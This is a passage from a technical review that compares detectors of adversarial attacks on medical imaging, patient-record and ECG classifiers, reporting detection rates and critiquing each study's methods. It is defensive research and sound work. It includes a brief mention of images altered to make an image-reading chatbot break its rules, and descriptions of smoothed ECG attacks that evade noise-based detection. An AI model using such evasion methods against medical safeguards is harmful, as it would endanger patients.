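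Xu, Evans and Qi compared MagNet and feature squeezing at equal false-positive rates. On digits, at 0.4%, MagNet detected 96% of successful attacks and feature squeezing 79%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.3%, MagNet detected 50% and feature squeezing 62%. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, MagNet also did well on digits but did worse than guessing on ImageNet. Autoencoders may be better at learning what digits look like than what photographs in general look like. Scans of one body part from one type of machine vary less than everyday photographs, so MagNet might do better on them.

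According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet is also less effective against EAD, an attack that keeps the sum of all pixel changes small, even when the attacker does not know that MagNet is in use.

The medical defense most similar to MagNet here is an autoencoder that cleans chest X-rays before a classifier checks them for pneumonia. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, found that PGD reduced accuracy by up to 67% and that the autoencoder improved it by up to 16%. These figures measure the accuracy of the diagnoses rather than how often attacks were detected.

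All of these results are for an attacker who ignores the defence. When Meng and Chen aimed the Carlini-Wagner attack at both the classifier and MagNet's rebuilding step, every adversarial image evaded the defence. Choosing at random among several autoencoders raised accuracy from 0% to 80%, as long as the attacker could not predict the choice.

### A vote over noisy copies

Xu, Zhang and Zhang object to resizing and compressing medical images because this can erase a lesion that occupies only a few pixels. Their method, MedRDF, makes 10,000 noisy copies of a scan, smooths each copy with a simple filter, runs the classifier on all of them, and takes the most common answer as the diagnosis.

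They used a collection of 3,886 chest X-rays, which the classifier sorted into COVID-19, viral pneumonia and normal, and one of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. They kept about 10% of the X-rays and 20% of the photographs for testing. The attacks changed pixels by up to 8/255, eight times the limit at which most of Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded. The best version for X-rays used "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns random pixels black or white, followed by a median filter. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, its accuracy was as follows:

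| Images | Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Classifier alone | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | MedRDF | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Skin lesions | Classifier alone | 73.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| | MedRDF | 68.7% | 66.4% | 69.1% |

The vote corrected nearly all the damage on X-rays. It lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point on X-rays and by more than four on skin lesions. It is hard to explain why MedRDF correctly diagnosed 78.5% of the skin images attacked with a seven-step version of PGD, since the classifier's accuracy on clean skin images was lower than that.

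A median filter without noise left all three networks in the study at 0% accuracy on X-rays under 100-step PGD. Feature squeezing flags an image only if squeezing changes the prediction, so with a similar median filter as its only squeezer, it would probably have missed many of these attacks.

MedRDF also produces a confidence score, K × (a − b) / n, where K is the number of possible diagnoses, n is the number of copies of the image, and a and b are the numbers of copies given the most common and second most common diagnoses. If there are three possible diagnoses, and 7,000 of 10,000 copies of an X-ray are classified as COVID-19 and 2,000 as viral pneumonia, the score is 3 × (7,000 − 2,000) / 10,000 = 1.5. The researchers suggest that a doctor recheck any X-ray that scores below 1.

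This score picks out doubtful diagnoses rather than attacks. With ResNet-50, 7.8% of clean X-rays scored below 1, compared with 9.0% of those altered by PGD. After a successful vote, the score doesn't distinguish an attacked X-ray from any other. This is fine for a hospital that mainly wants correct diagnoses, and the rule caught most of the errors. Among clean X-rays, 7.2% were misdiagnosed and scored below 1, while 1.4% were misdiagnosed and scored above it.

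A hospital could turn MedRDF into a detector by flagging every scan for which the vote disagrees with the classifier's original answer. The researchers did not test this, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The classifier was wrong on every X-ray altered by PGD, and the vote was right on 91.4% of them, so the detector would have flagged at least 91.4%. It would also have flagged between 1% and 16% of clean X-rays, depending on how far the errors of the vote and the classifier overlapped.

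The 10,000 copies took 3.8 seconds per X-ray. In a test with a smaller network, 100 copies took 0.1 seconds and lowered accuracy under attack by only about one point.

### Eight noisy copies and a cut-off

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska use noise to detect attacks directly and need only eight copies. Their classifiers give each scan a number between 0 (healthy) and 1 (diseased). The test works as follows:

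1. Run the classifier on the scan.
2. Add faint Gaussian noise, meaning random changes that follow a bell curve, and run the classifier again.
3. Repeat the second step eight times and take the median, so that one unlucky draw of noise does not decide the result.
4. Flag the scan if its prediction has moved towards the other class by more than twice the standard deviation of the changes seen in clean scans.

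In this invented example, the standard deviation for clean scans is 0.06, so the cut-off is 0.12:

| | Clean X-ray of a healthy patient | Attacked X-ray of a patient with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the attack | – | 0.93 |
| Prediction the hospital sees | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Predictions for eight noisy copies | 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.31 | 0.58, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 |
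| Median | 0.095 | 0.76 |
| Change | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| Result | Accepted | Flagged |

One noisy copy of the clean X-ray jumped to 0.31, which would have caused a false alarm on its own, but a single outlier has little effect on the median. The median for the attacked X-ray's noisy copies also gives the right diagnosis, since it is on the "diseased" side of 0.5.

The cut-off may let through more clean scans than the 95% the researchers expect. If the changes followed a normal distribution centred on zero and only movement towards the other class counted, about 2.3% of clean scans would exceed the cut-off.

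The researchers say the method works because noise affects the attacker's changes much more than it affects the image. As evidence, they report an average squared difference of 0.001 after adding noise to a scan and 0.225 after adding it to the attacker's changes alone. But the same noise alters any picture by about the same amount per pixel (here 0.03², or roughly 0.001), so they must have rescaled the attacker's changes before measuring. The noise also does not remove those changes from the scan. The idea of small pockets of wrong answers explains the results better.

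### What the noise test detected

The experiment covered 5,856 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, 7,023 brain MRI scans with and without tumours, and 3,200 fundus images. The fundus collection labels 46 conditions, which the researchers merged into a single "diseased" class. They trained two convolutional networks (ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3) and a vision transformer (ViT-B16) on each dataset. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 89% to 99%.

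They attacked the test images with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. The first three changed pixels by 0.001 to 0.01. The table gives the detection rate and then the false-positive rate, averaged over the four attacks:

| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Fundus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
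| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

The overall average was 94.8% detection at a 3.0% false-positive rate. The abstract's "up to 99.8%" is the best of 36 results, for DeepFool on brain MRI with ResNet50V2. The worst was 81.7%, for FGSM on fundus images with the same network.

The average for DeepFool was 95.4%, even though this attack was the hardest for Uwimana and Senanayake's feature-based detectors. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so a little noise can push the prediction back across it. A hospital might therefore gain from running both kinds of detector, although this would raise more false alarms.

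### Why the average may be too high

The main results include only images that the classifier originally got right and attacks that succeeded. This is reasonable, because an attack that leaves the prediction unchanged does not produce an adversarial input by the usual definition. However, the results cover very different shares of the attempted attacks, since BIM and PGD changed the prediction for 93% to 100% of images and FGSM for only 71%.

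A separate test kept the failed attacks. It used only ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays, with a cut-off chosen by hand. The researchers repeated it with stricter and looser limits on how far the classifier's prediction for the original image could be from the correct answer:

| Largest distance from the correct answer | X-rays | Attacked X-rays flagged | Clean X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 429 | 98.0% | 1.8% |
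| 0.3 | 481 | 97.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.4 | 529 | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 557 | 93.8% | 3.0% |
| 1.0 (all X-rays) | 624 | 86.1% | 3.0% |

The 86.1% detection rate in the last row is probably too low, although it looks more realistic than the 99.1% in the main results. The last row adds the 67 X-rays that the classifier misclassified before any attack, which an attacker had no need to alter. The detector flagged only about 15 of them (22%). Without these X-rays, but with failed attacks still included, the rate is 93.8%.

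The 98.0% in the first row is too optimistic. The researchers suggest that doctors could rely only on confident predictions, but their selection used the correct diagnosis and the prediction for the unaltered scan. A hospital that suspects an attack has neither, only the prediction for the scan it received, which an attack may have made more or less confident. Even with perfect information, the strictest limit would exclude 31% of the X-rays.

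The choice of noise strength is another reason for caution. The researchers tried five strengths, from 0.01 to 0.05, and used the one that worked best overall, 0.03, for all 36 results. Because they used the same strength for every network, dataset and attack, this choice probably inflated the average only slightly. But the best strength was 0.01 for DeepFool and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the other attacks, depending on the network and the type of scan. A hospital with only clean images could measure how much noise its classifier tolerates, but not how much is needed to expose an attack.

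The most serious limitation is that each attack stopped as soon as the prediction changed, so the attacked images probably lay just past the decision boundary, where the noise test works best. MedRDF's results on skin lesions suggest that attacks that keep going may be harder to detect. With Gaussian noise and no filter, its vote over noisy copies was right on 69.9% of clean images, close to the classifier's usual 73.0%, but on only 5.4% of images after 100 steps of PGD. The noise rarely changed the prediction on either clean or attacked images, so a test that looks for large changes would presumably have missed many of the attacks. Adding a median filter raised the 5.4% to 57.9%, so smoothing the noisy copies might also make the noise test more reliable. These images were tiny and the attack was large, so the problem may be less severe on full-size scans.

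Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska expect patches to be harder to detect than changes spread over the whole image, because faint noise barely affects patches. They say a radiologist would easily see a patch on a scan. They also argue, but did not test, that attackers who know about the noise would struggle to evade detection. However, other researchers have made adversarial electrocardiograms that remain effective when noise is added.

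### Statistics of the image alone

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not use the classifier under attack. It reduces each image to 51 numbers and passes them to a separate, small classifier. Nine numbers describe how much fine and coarse detail the image contains, because attacks tend to add fine detail. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and in which directions. Two measure edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

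For each attack, the researchers used 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 clean images. When they trained and tested on the same attack, accuracy was 97.8% to 99.9%. They then trained on one attack and tested on others, using three types of small classifier: a support vector machine (SVM), a neural network, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The table below includes DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs.

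| Attack used in training | SVM | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| PGD | 97.3% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| DAmageNet | 97.9% | 93.8% | 98.1% |

These average accuracies are slightly inflated because each includes a mixed test set that also contains the training attack. The paper calls XGBoost the best overall, but the SVM had a higher average accuracy, at 96.9% compared with 95.2%. The detector fits the second meaning of "attack-agnostic" because it is trained on one attack and tested on another.

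The lowest accuracy was 86.2%, for the neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC in that test was 99.2%, so it still ranked nearly all adversarial images above clean ones, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. Resetting the cut-off on clean images might recover much of the lost accuracy without any examples of the new attack.

Yang, Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that a straight boundary can separate clean from adversarial images in the space of the 51 numbers. They draw a boundary halfway between one clean image and its adversarial copy, which is possible for any two different points. This doesn't show that a single boundary works for thousands of images, so the evidence for FeatureLens comes only from the experiments.

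The main results include no named medical dataset. A further test, on photographs altered to make a chatbot that accepts images break its rules, suggests that small changes could be harder to detect. Detection accuracy was 98.2% when the attacker could change pixels without limit but 86.8% when the limit was 16/255, and attacks on medical classifiers can succeed with a limit of 1/255.

### Asking a picture-and-text model

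Krakover and colleagues presented their CLIP-based detector, A4D, at the computer vision conference ECCV 2026. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared directly, and an image scores high on a phrase that describes it. A4D scores each image against ten phrases about noise and tampering. Using 200 clean images, it finds the combination of these scores that varies most between images. The value of that combination for a new image is its detection score.

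In these tests, attacks often pushed images in the direction in which clean images vary most, though nothing guarantees that they will. The AUCs below are for small photographs from Tiny-ImageNet. Square is a black-box attack that finds its changes by querying the classifier. Every attack with a per-pixel limit used 8/255.

| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
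| FGSM | 99.6% | 94.7% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| PGD | 99.7% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| BIM | 99.4% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 83.2% |
| Square | 93.6% | 95.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78.0% | 86.3% | 77.3% | 62.8% |
| DeepFool | 77.6% | 85.6% | 78.6% | 63.5% |

A4D does not use the classifier, but its results depend on which classifier the attacker targets, because the same attack changes an image differently for different networks. It performs worst on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, whose changes look less like noise.

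Krakover and colleagues also tested a much simpler detector, a standard estimate of image noise based on wavelets, which separate fine detail from coarse. Its AUC was 94% to 99.6% on FGSM but only about 50% on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. CLIP's advantage is therefore clearest on the attacks that leave little visible noise, although it also performs worst on them.

The choice of phrases matters a great deal. "An image with noise" separated clean from adversarial images well for most attacks, while "A noisy image" was nearly useless. The validation set used to choose the phrases and the method of combining their scores may have been the test set, because the results for DeiT-Small are identical on both for all seven attacks. Any such overlap probably mattered little for the choice of method, since taking the highest phrase score instead lowered the average AUC only from 92.5% to 91.5%.

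Krakover and colleagues did not test A4D on medical images. Their second dataset contains photographs of road surfaces. They chose it because it was released after CLIP, so CLIP could not have been trained on it. The phrases would need to be checked again on scans, because a low-dose X-ray is "an image with noise" even when it has not been attacked. The method also relies on the 200 clean images resembling the ones it will later check, so a hospital that replaced its scanner would probably have to recalibrate the detector.

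## Detectors for patient records and vital signs

A little noise or smoothing rarely harms a picture, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike and no single pixel matters much. An intensive-care record is a table with a row for each hour and a column for each measurement, so neighbouring cells often differ and a single value can matter a lot. A filter that averaged neighbouring cells would mix heart rate with blood pressure. Wang (2022) argues more generally in *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* that image methods do not transfer directly to sequential data, such as health records and text.

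### How records differ from images

Patient records are sparse because staff measure most things only occasionally. A monitor may record heart rate continuously while the laboratory reports one calcium value a day. Software usually fills the gaps, for example with an average, so many of the numbers a detector receives are not measurements. Other entries are codes, which cannot change by a small amount. In *RADAR*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) argue that ordinary distance measures may therefore fail to show how similar two records are.

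The order of the entries matters too. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that changing a distant hour may have less effect than changing a recent one, and that some measurements tolerate more change than others. Wang and colleagues' attacks mostly changed the last hours of a stay. A detector that averages its error over the whole stay would dilute such changes.

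A small numerical change can also have a large clinical effect. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses 125 mg/dL as the highest normal blood glucose for a fasting patient. An attack that adds 20 mg/dL turns a normal reading of 110 into a high reading of 130, which could prompt a dose of insulin that the patient doesn't need. The altered reading is visible on the screen, but the change goes unnoticed because 130 is a believable value.

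Believable readings also vary widely between patients. Elnawawy and colleagues counted outliers, meaning clean values unusually far from the median. In their sepsis data, outliers made up less than 5% of values for the average patient but 37% for one patient. In their diabetes data, the average was 12% and the highest was 19%. These outliers may come from illness, meals or sensor faults, and a detector that looks for unusual values will tend to flag them.

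### How RADAR works

RADAR adapts MagNet, the autoencoder-based image detector, to time-series records. Wang and colleagues tested it on the task of predicting death, using 33,521 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, of which 3,177 had the positive label. Each stay has 19 measurements for each of 48 hours, or 912 numbers, which the researchers scaled to between 0 and 1.

The autoencoder uses LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. RADAR processes a stay as follows:

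1. One set of LSTMs reads the stay from the first hour to the last, and another reads it backwards, so that the network can interpret each hour in the light of what came before and after.
2. The network compresses what it has read into two short lists, of 16 and 32 numbers.
3. A decoder rebuilds all 48 hours. A mechanism called attention lets it draw on the LSTMs' memory of particular hours, because two short lists may not hold everything about a long stay.
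4. The classifier predicts the outcome twice, once from the original record and once from the rebuilt one.
5. RADAR computes three scores and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds its cut-off.

Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on clean stays. They expected it to rebuild clean records well and to pull adversarial ones back towards normal.

The first score is the reconstruction error, measured either as the sum of all the differences between the original and rebuilt records or as the largest single difference. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions:

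JSD(p, q) = ½ × Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ × Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here p holds the predicted probabilities for the original record, q those for the rebuilt record, and m the average of the two. The third score, which MagNet does not use, is the entropy of the prediction for the rebuilt record:

H(q) = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

With two possible outcomes, both scores run from 0 to 0.693. Entropy is highest when the classifier gives each outcome a probability of 50%.

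Suppose an attack lowers a dying patient's predicted risk of death to 10%, and rebuilding the record partly undoes the attack, raising the predicted risk to 45%. The divergence between the two predictions is only 0.08, about an eighth of its maximum, but the entropy of the second prediction is 0.688, nearly its maximum. Entropy can therefore expose an attack that rebuilding has only partly reversed.

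However, entropy does not take the original prediction into account. If a patient's true risk is 45%, the entropy is just as high even when nobody has altered the record. The score therefore flags uncertain cases as well as attacks, much like MedRDF's confidence score for scans.

Better reconstruction improves detection only up to a point. An autoencoder that could rebuild any record would also rebuild adversarial ones, so the reconstruction error could not be used to distinguish them from clean records. Wang and colleagues expected attention to improve detection by improving reconstruction, but it also makes this failure more likely because the decoder no longer depends entirely on the 48 compressed numbers.

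### What three checks cost in false alarms

Wang and colleagues suggest setting the cut-off for each of RADAR's three checks so that, for example, 95% of clean records pass. If the checks were independent, only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of clean records would pass all three, and RADAR would flag the other 14.3%. Lowering that share to 5% would require each check to pass about 98.3% of clean records, and each would then miss more attacks.

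The checks are not fully independent, because the second and third both use the prediction for the rebuilt record. The true share of clean records flagged is between 5%, if all three checks flag the same records, and 15%, if they never overlap. Wang and colleagues used a 95% pass rate in their main tests but do not say whether it applied to each check or to all three together.

### What RADAR detected

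RADAR caught more than 90% of adversarial records. The researchers tested it against two types of attack. One limits the sum of all the changes, which concentrates them on a few entries, while the other limits the largest single change, which spreads smaller changes more evenly. RADAR detected more of both types as the changes grew, and its entropy check contributed most. RADAR did far better than a version with only MagNet's two scores. Detection fell when the researchers loosened the cut-offs to let more clean records through. Another attack, designed to make altered records more realistic, fooled the classifier more often, and RADAR caught it less often.

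The headline figure probably describes attacks that changed records more than necessary. In the detection tests, the attack kept altering each record until the change exceeded a threshold between 0.5 and 1.5, even if the prediction had already changed. In a separate test that stopped once the prediction changed, the attacks that tried to stay small needed a total change of 0.5 to 0.9 on average, and a largest single change of 0.12 to 0.14. If the thresholds measured total change, the higher ones were well above what an attacker needs, and if they measured the largest single change, even the lowest was about four times too large.

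When RADAR flags a record, it also reverses the classifier's prediction, which is possible because there are only two outcomes. Wang and colleagues report that this did not lower accuracy on clean records and sometimes raised it. If so, the classifier must have been wrong on about half or more of the clean records that RADAR flagged, so many of these false alarms would have been worth a doctor's review. The classifier made many mistakes. It was right on 89.4% of stays, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been right on 90.5%.

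RADAR fits the fourth meaning of "attack-agnostic" if the researchers also chose its other settings without looking at attacks. Its results look much better than those of Watson and Al Moubayed, whose SHAP autoencoders reached only 53% to 66% accuracy on patient records. Even with 14% false alarms, a 90% detection rate would give about 88% accuracy on a balanced test. But Watson and Al Moubayed used a different attack, LAVA, which alters coded entries, whereas RADAR was tested only on continuous measurements such as temperature and glucose. RADAR's researchers had also replaced outliers before training, so the clean records were tidier than those in a working hospital. The evidence for RADAR comes from one dataset and one classifier.

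### Checking a patient's notes against the measurements

A patient's record usually describes the same illness in several forms, and an attacker may be able to alter only one of them. Wang, Park and colleagues (2020) used this idea to build MATCH, a detector described in *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*. MATCH checks discharge summaries, which an outside dictation company may produce, against vital signs and laboratory results.

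One network reads the summary and another reads 90 measurements over the last 120 hours of the stay. Both predict whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days. MATCH passes the deep features of both networks through two further networks, which learn from clean patient data to map both sets of features to nearly the same point. It flags a patient if the two points are too far apart. The mapping networks could meet this training goal by sending every patient to the same point, which would make the check useless. The paper describes no safeguard against this, but the results show that it did not happen completely.

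The researchers altered up to 16% of the words in each summary. One attack swapped words for others with a similar meaning, and the other introduced misspellings. MATCH caught just over 60% of the altered summaries under each attack, while flagging 20% of clean summaries in the word-swap test and 30% in the misspelling test. Adding a spelling check brought detection of the misspelling attack close to 100% with almost no false alarms. It did little against swapped words, because those summaries contained about as many misspellings as clean ones.

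The results for swapped words are weak, perhaps because the two sources agree only loosely even in clean records. The network using the measurements had an AUC of 0.65 for predicting readmission, compared with 0.768 for the network using the summaries. MATCH also reversed the prediction for each flagged patient, which raised the accuracy of the readmission predictions under the strongest word-swapping attack from 40.7% to 52.5%, compared with 67.2% on clean summaries.

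### Training on the patients who are hardest to attack

RADAR treats all clean stays alike in training. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that training this way makes detectors too tolerant, because some patients' irregular readings widen the range that counts as normal. One of their diabetes patients often had glucose levels above 130 mg/dL without any attack. A detector trained on all 12 patients missed many of this patient's altered readings, but fewer of those from another patient with steadier glucose.

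Their method, ROAST, is a way of choosing training data for existing detectors. The researchers tried it on three collections, altering one vital sign in each:

| Data | What the classifier predicts | Patients | Altered sign | Range for altered values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | Future blood glucose | 12 | Glucose | 125–499 mg/dL fasting, 180–499 after a meal |
| MIMIC | Death | 13,000 | Pacemaker rate | 150–200 beats per minute |
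| PhysioNet CinC | Sepsis | 40,336 | Heart rate | 120–140 beats per minute |

ROAST works in four steps:

1. Attack each patient's data and record how the altered values differ from the originals.
2. Give each moment an impact score, which is the squared difference multiplied by a weight for how strongly that vital sign is associated with the outcome.
3. Sort the patients into two groups by how their scores develop over time, and call the group with the lower typical score "less vulnerable".
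4. Train the detector on clean and adversarial data from the less vulnerable group alone, in equal amounts.

The less vulnerable group contained three of the 12 diabetes patients, 889 of the 13,000 in MIMIC and 11,299 of the 40,336 in the sepsis data. The last step uses adversarial data to keep the detector from defining normal so narrowly that it flags too many clean readings.

The impact score is a questionable measure of vulnerability. With only one altered sign per collection, the weight is the same for every patient, so the score depends only on how far the attack moved the readings. FGSM moves every value by the same amount, which would give all patients the same score unless the limits on plausible values reduced some of the changes. The score also treats patients whose readings must move further before the prediction changes as easier to fool, when they would usually be considered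 harder to fool. In the diabetes data, however, the attack succeeded less often on two of the three patients that ROAST labelled less vulnerable.

### How much ROAST improved detection

The five detectors were a nearest-neighbour method, a one-class support vector machine, Deep SVDD, an LSTM autoencoder and MAD-GAN. The nearest-neighbour method flags readings far from their closest training examples. The support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data, and Deep SVDD does something similar with a neural network. MAD-GAN learns how several signals normally move together by training one network to imitate them and another to spot the imitations. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and URET, a black-box method that searches through permitted changes to a record.

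The main comparison used three of the detectors. Compared with training on clean data from all patients, ROAST raised the detection rate, in relative terms, by an average of 16.2% against URET and 3.93% against FGSM. The URET average covers nine combinations of detector and data, including an 89.8% gain for the support vector machine on MIMIC. Without that result, the average gain would be about 7%.

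Averaged over all five detectors, four attacks and three collections, the detection rate for the more vulnerable patients rose from 65% to 71% with ROAST. The rate for the less vulnerable patients was 72%. Leaving the more vulnerable patients out of the training data therefore did not reduce their protection on average. But the detectors still missed more than a quarter of the altered data in both groups.

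The results against FGSM also show what happened to precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

| Detector | Relative gain in detection rate | Precision, all patients, clean data | Precision, ROAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 9.90% | 60.1% | 39.3% |
| One-class support vector machine | 1.88% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| MAD-GAN | None | 99.96% | 99.96% |

The nearest-neighbour method's gain came with lower precision, and about six in ten of its alarms after ROAST were false. Elnawawy and colleagues explain that this method depends heavily on which examples lie nearby, so removing most patients leaves some clean readings without close neighbours. Against URET, precision fell in only one of the nine combinations, by 5%.

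MAD-GAN rarely raised a false alarm, and on the diabetes and MIMIC data it had the highest detection rate of the three detectors even without ROAST. ROAST cut MAD-GAN's training time by 71% to 97% but did not improve its detection. In these tests, the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of patients.

The other two detectors probably have low precision because of their settings. Elnawawy and colleagues set the nearest-neighbour cut-off at the median score of the training data and gave the support vector machine an equivalent setting, so a detector trained on clean data flags about half of its own training examples. They kept these settings fixed so that only the training data would differ between tests, which makes the comparison fairer but the error rates unrealistic. A detector that flagged half of all readings at random would catch 50% of attacks, so the 65% average before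 ROAST is a low starting point.

Another weakness of the MIMIC test is that the study's largest gain comes from an attack that needed no machine learning to detect. The researchers chose altered pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats per minute because this range lies just above the highest rate in the data, 130. A rule that flagged every rate above 130 would have caught all of these values with no false alarms on the recorded data.

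### Why ROAST is only partly attack-agnostic

ROAST needs attacks twice, first to sort the patients and then to supply half of the training data. At best it is attack-agnostic in the second sense, in which a researcher trains on one attack and tests on another. The detectors learn without labels marking which examples are adversarial, but those examples still influence what they learn. A hospital would also have to attack its own classifier before it could build the detector. In the study, the attacks took about 25 minutes per patient for the glucose model and a few seconds or less for the other two.

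Elnawawy and colleagues checked whether the method depended on the attack used to sort the patients. The average detection rate was 73% when they used the same attack for sorting and testing, and 71% when they used different ones, so the choice of patients seems to carry over to other attacks. They do not specify which attack supplied the adversarial training data in each test, so it is less clear whether the detectors themselves faced an unseen attack.

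PGD was the exception, because selecting patients made detection slightly worse. ROAST detected 62% of PGD attacks on average, compared with 65% for detectors trained on clean and adversarial data from all patients.

### Altered heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a continuous line. Neighbouring points on the line are alike, as neighbouring pixels are, so an ECG resembles an image more than a table of measurements does. Even so, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that standard PGD, an image method, produces small square steps that no heart would make. Two clinicians could tell the PGD version from the original in 95% of pairs.

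The researchers therefore smoothed the attack by averaging each change with its neighbours in time. The clinicians then picked out the altered tracing in 62% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They judged that 98.6% of altered tracings showed the same heart rhythm as the original. The classifier had labelled 88% of clean tracings correctly, and the attack changed its answer on 74% of those. Tampering with a live signal is harder. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) fed altered heartbeats into a sensor's readings and changed the diagnosis in only three to five of 40 attempts.

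Han and colleagues then tested whether noise would undo their attack. They added random noise to the altered tracings, smoothed the result, and found that 87.6% of the examples could remain adversarial. They repeated this 1,000 times for one tracing, and the classifier was wrong every time. This is a problem for detectors like that of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, which add faint noise and look for a prediction that moves back towards the right answer. The smooth attack seems to push tracings into a region of wrong answers too broad for noise to move them out of.

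The 87.6% figure does not measure the share of attacks that such a detector would miss. Han and colleagues smoothed the noise before testing it, and the filters they describe would reduce it to about 30% of its original strength. They also limited the total change to the size allowed for the original attack. A detector would do neither. It could also flag a tracing whose predicted probability moved noticeably, even if the diagnosis stayed wrong. In addition, "could remain adversarial" may mean only that at least one noisy version of each example still fooled the classifier.

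Stronger noise might expose more attacks, but it would also disturb clean tracings. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* measured the effect of ordinary interference on classifiers that read ECGs converted into images. Patient movement and shifting electrodes lowered the F1 score by about 0.1 for one type of image and 0.2 for another, while slow drift of the whole line lowered it by less than 0.04. A noise test that disturbed clean tracings as much as patient movement does would need a loose cut-off to avoid constant false alarms. In addition, one of the four possible answers from Han and colleagues' classifier was "noise", so adding noise to a clean tracing could correctly change the answer to "noise".

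### Detectors tested on heart tracings and other signals

Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tested a different approach against both PGD and the smooth attack. They trained several classifiers and treated a tracing as uncertain when they disagreed. But networks trained on the same task tend to learn the same weaknesses, so one attack can fool them all in the same way.

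Two methods made the networks differ. The first penalises networks during training if their deep features are correlated. The second splits the signal by frequency and trains one network on the slow waves and another on the fast ones. Neither needs adversarial examples. Training each network took roughly six hours. The first method added about ten minutes to this, and the second added no noticeable time.

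On single-lead ECG tracings, the combination of both methods was best at being certain when right and uncertain when wrong under the stronger attacks, including versions aimed at all the networks at once. This measure suits a hospital that wants to send doubtful tracings to a cardiologist. It is not a detection rate, because a confident, correct answer to an altered tracing counts as a success, and so does an uncertain answer to a clean tracing that the networks misread.

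In *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar present a detector for any kind of signal. It turns the signal into a square picture called a recurrence plot, in which each pixel shows how much the signal differs between two moments. An attack shows up as small specks. The detector makes two more versions of the picture, one with the specks suppressed and one with them amplified, and computes two numbers from each of the three pictures. A one-class support vector machine learns the normal range of these six numbers from clean signals.

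The researchers tested the detector on all 85 datasets in a public archive of signals, against FGSM, BIM, MIM and PGD. It ranked above an earlier clean-only detector, which gave no usable results on 13 of the datasets. On two datasets, they also plotted the six numbers for signals with random noise as strong as the attack, and these formed a separate group from both the clean and the adversarial signals. That is encouraging for ECGs, where harmless noise is common, but a support vector machine trained only on clean signals might still flag the noisy ones.

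The archive includes some ECGs, but the researchers report rankings across all the datasets, not detection rates for ECGs alone. They also did not test a smooth attack like Han and colleagues', which could be much harder for this detector to catch because it avoids the abrupt local changes that produce specks. Long recordings are another obstacle because the number of pixels in the picture grows with the square of the signal's length. The detector was slower than its predecessor on the longest signal in the archive, which has 2,709 time steps. An ECG sampled 300 times a second reaches that length in nine seconds, and a one-minute recording would produce a picture of 324 million pixels.

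## Comparison with defences built for known attacks

A hospital that is willing to attack its own classifier can also train a detector on labelled examples of particular attacks, or retrain the classifier on attacked images so that it still diagnoses them correctly. Both methods use information about attacks that a detector trained only on clean images lacks, so they should do better when the attacker uses the kind of attack they were trained on.

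### What each defence needs

To build a detector for known attacks, an engineer attacks a set of clean scans, labels the altered copies 1 and the originals 0, and trains a second classifier to tell them apart. The engineer makes the altered copies only once. The diagnostic classifier is unchanged, so the detector affects results on clean scans only through false alarms. But if the detector misses an attack, the diagnosis remains wrong. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to detectors in general.

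Adversarial training changes the diagnostic classifier itself. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

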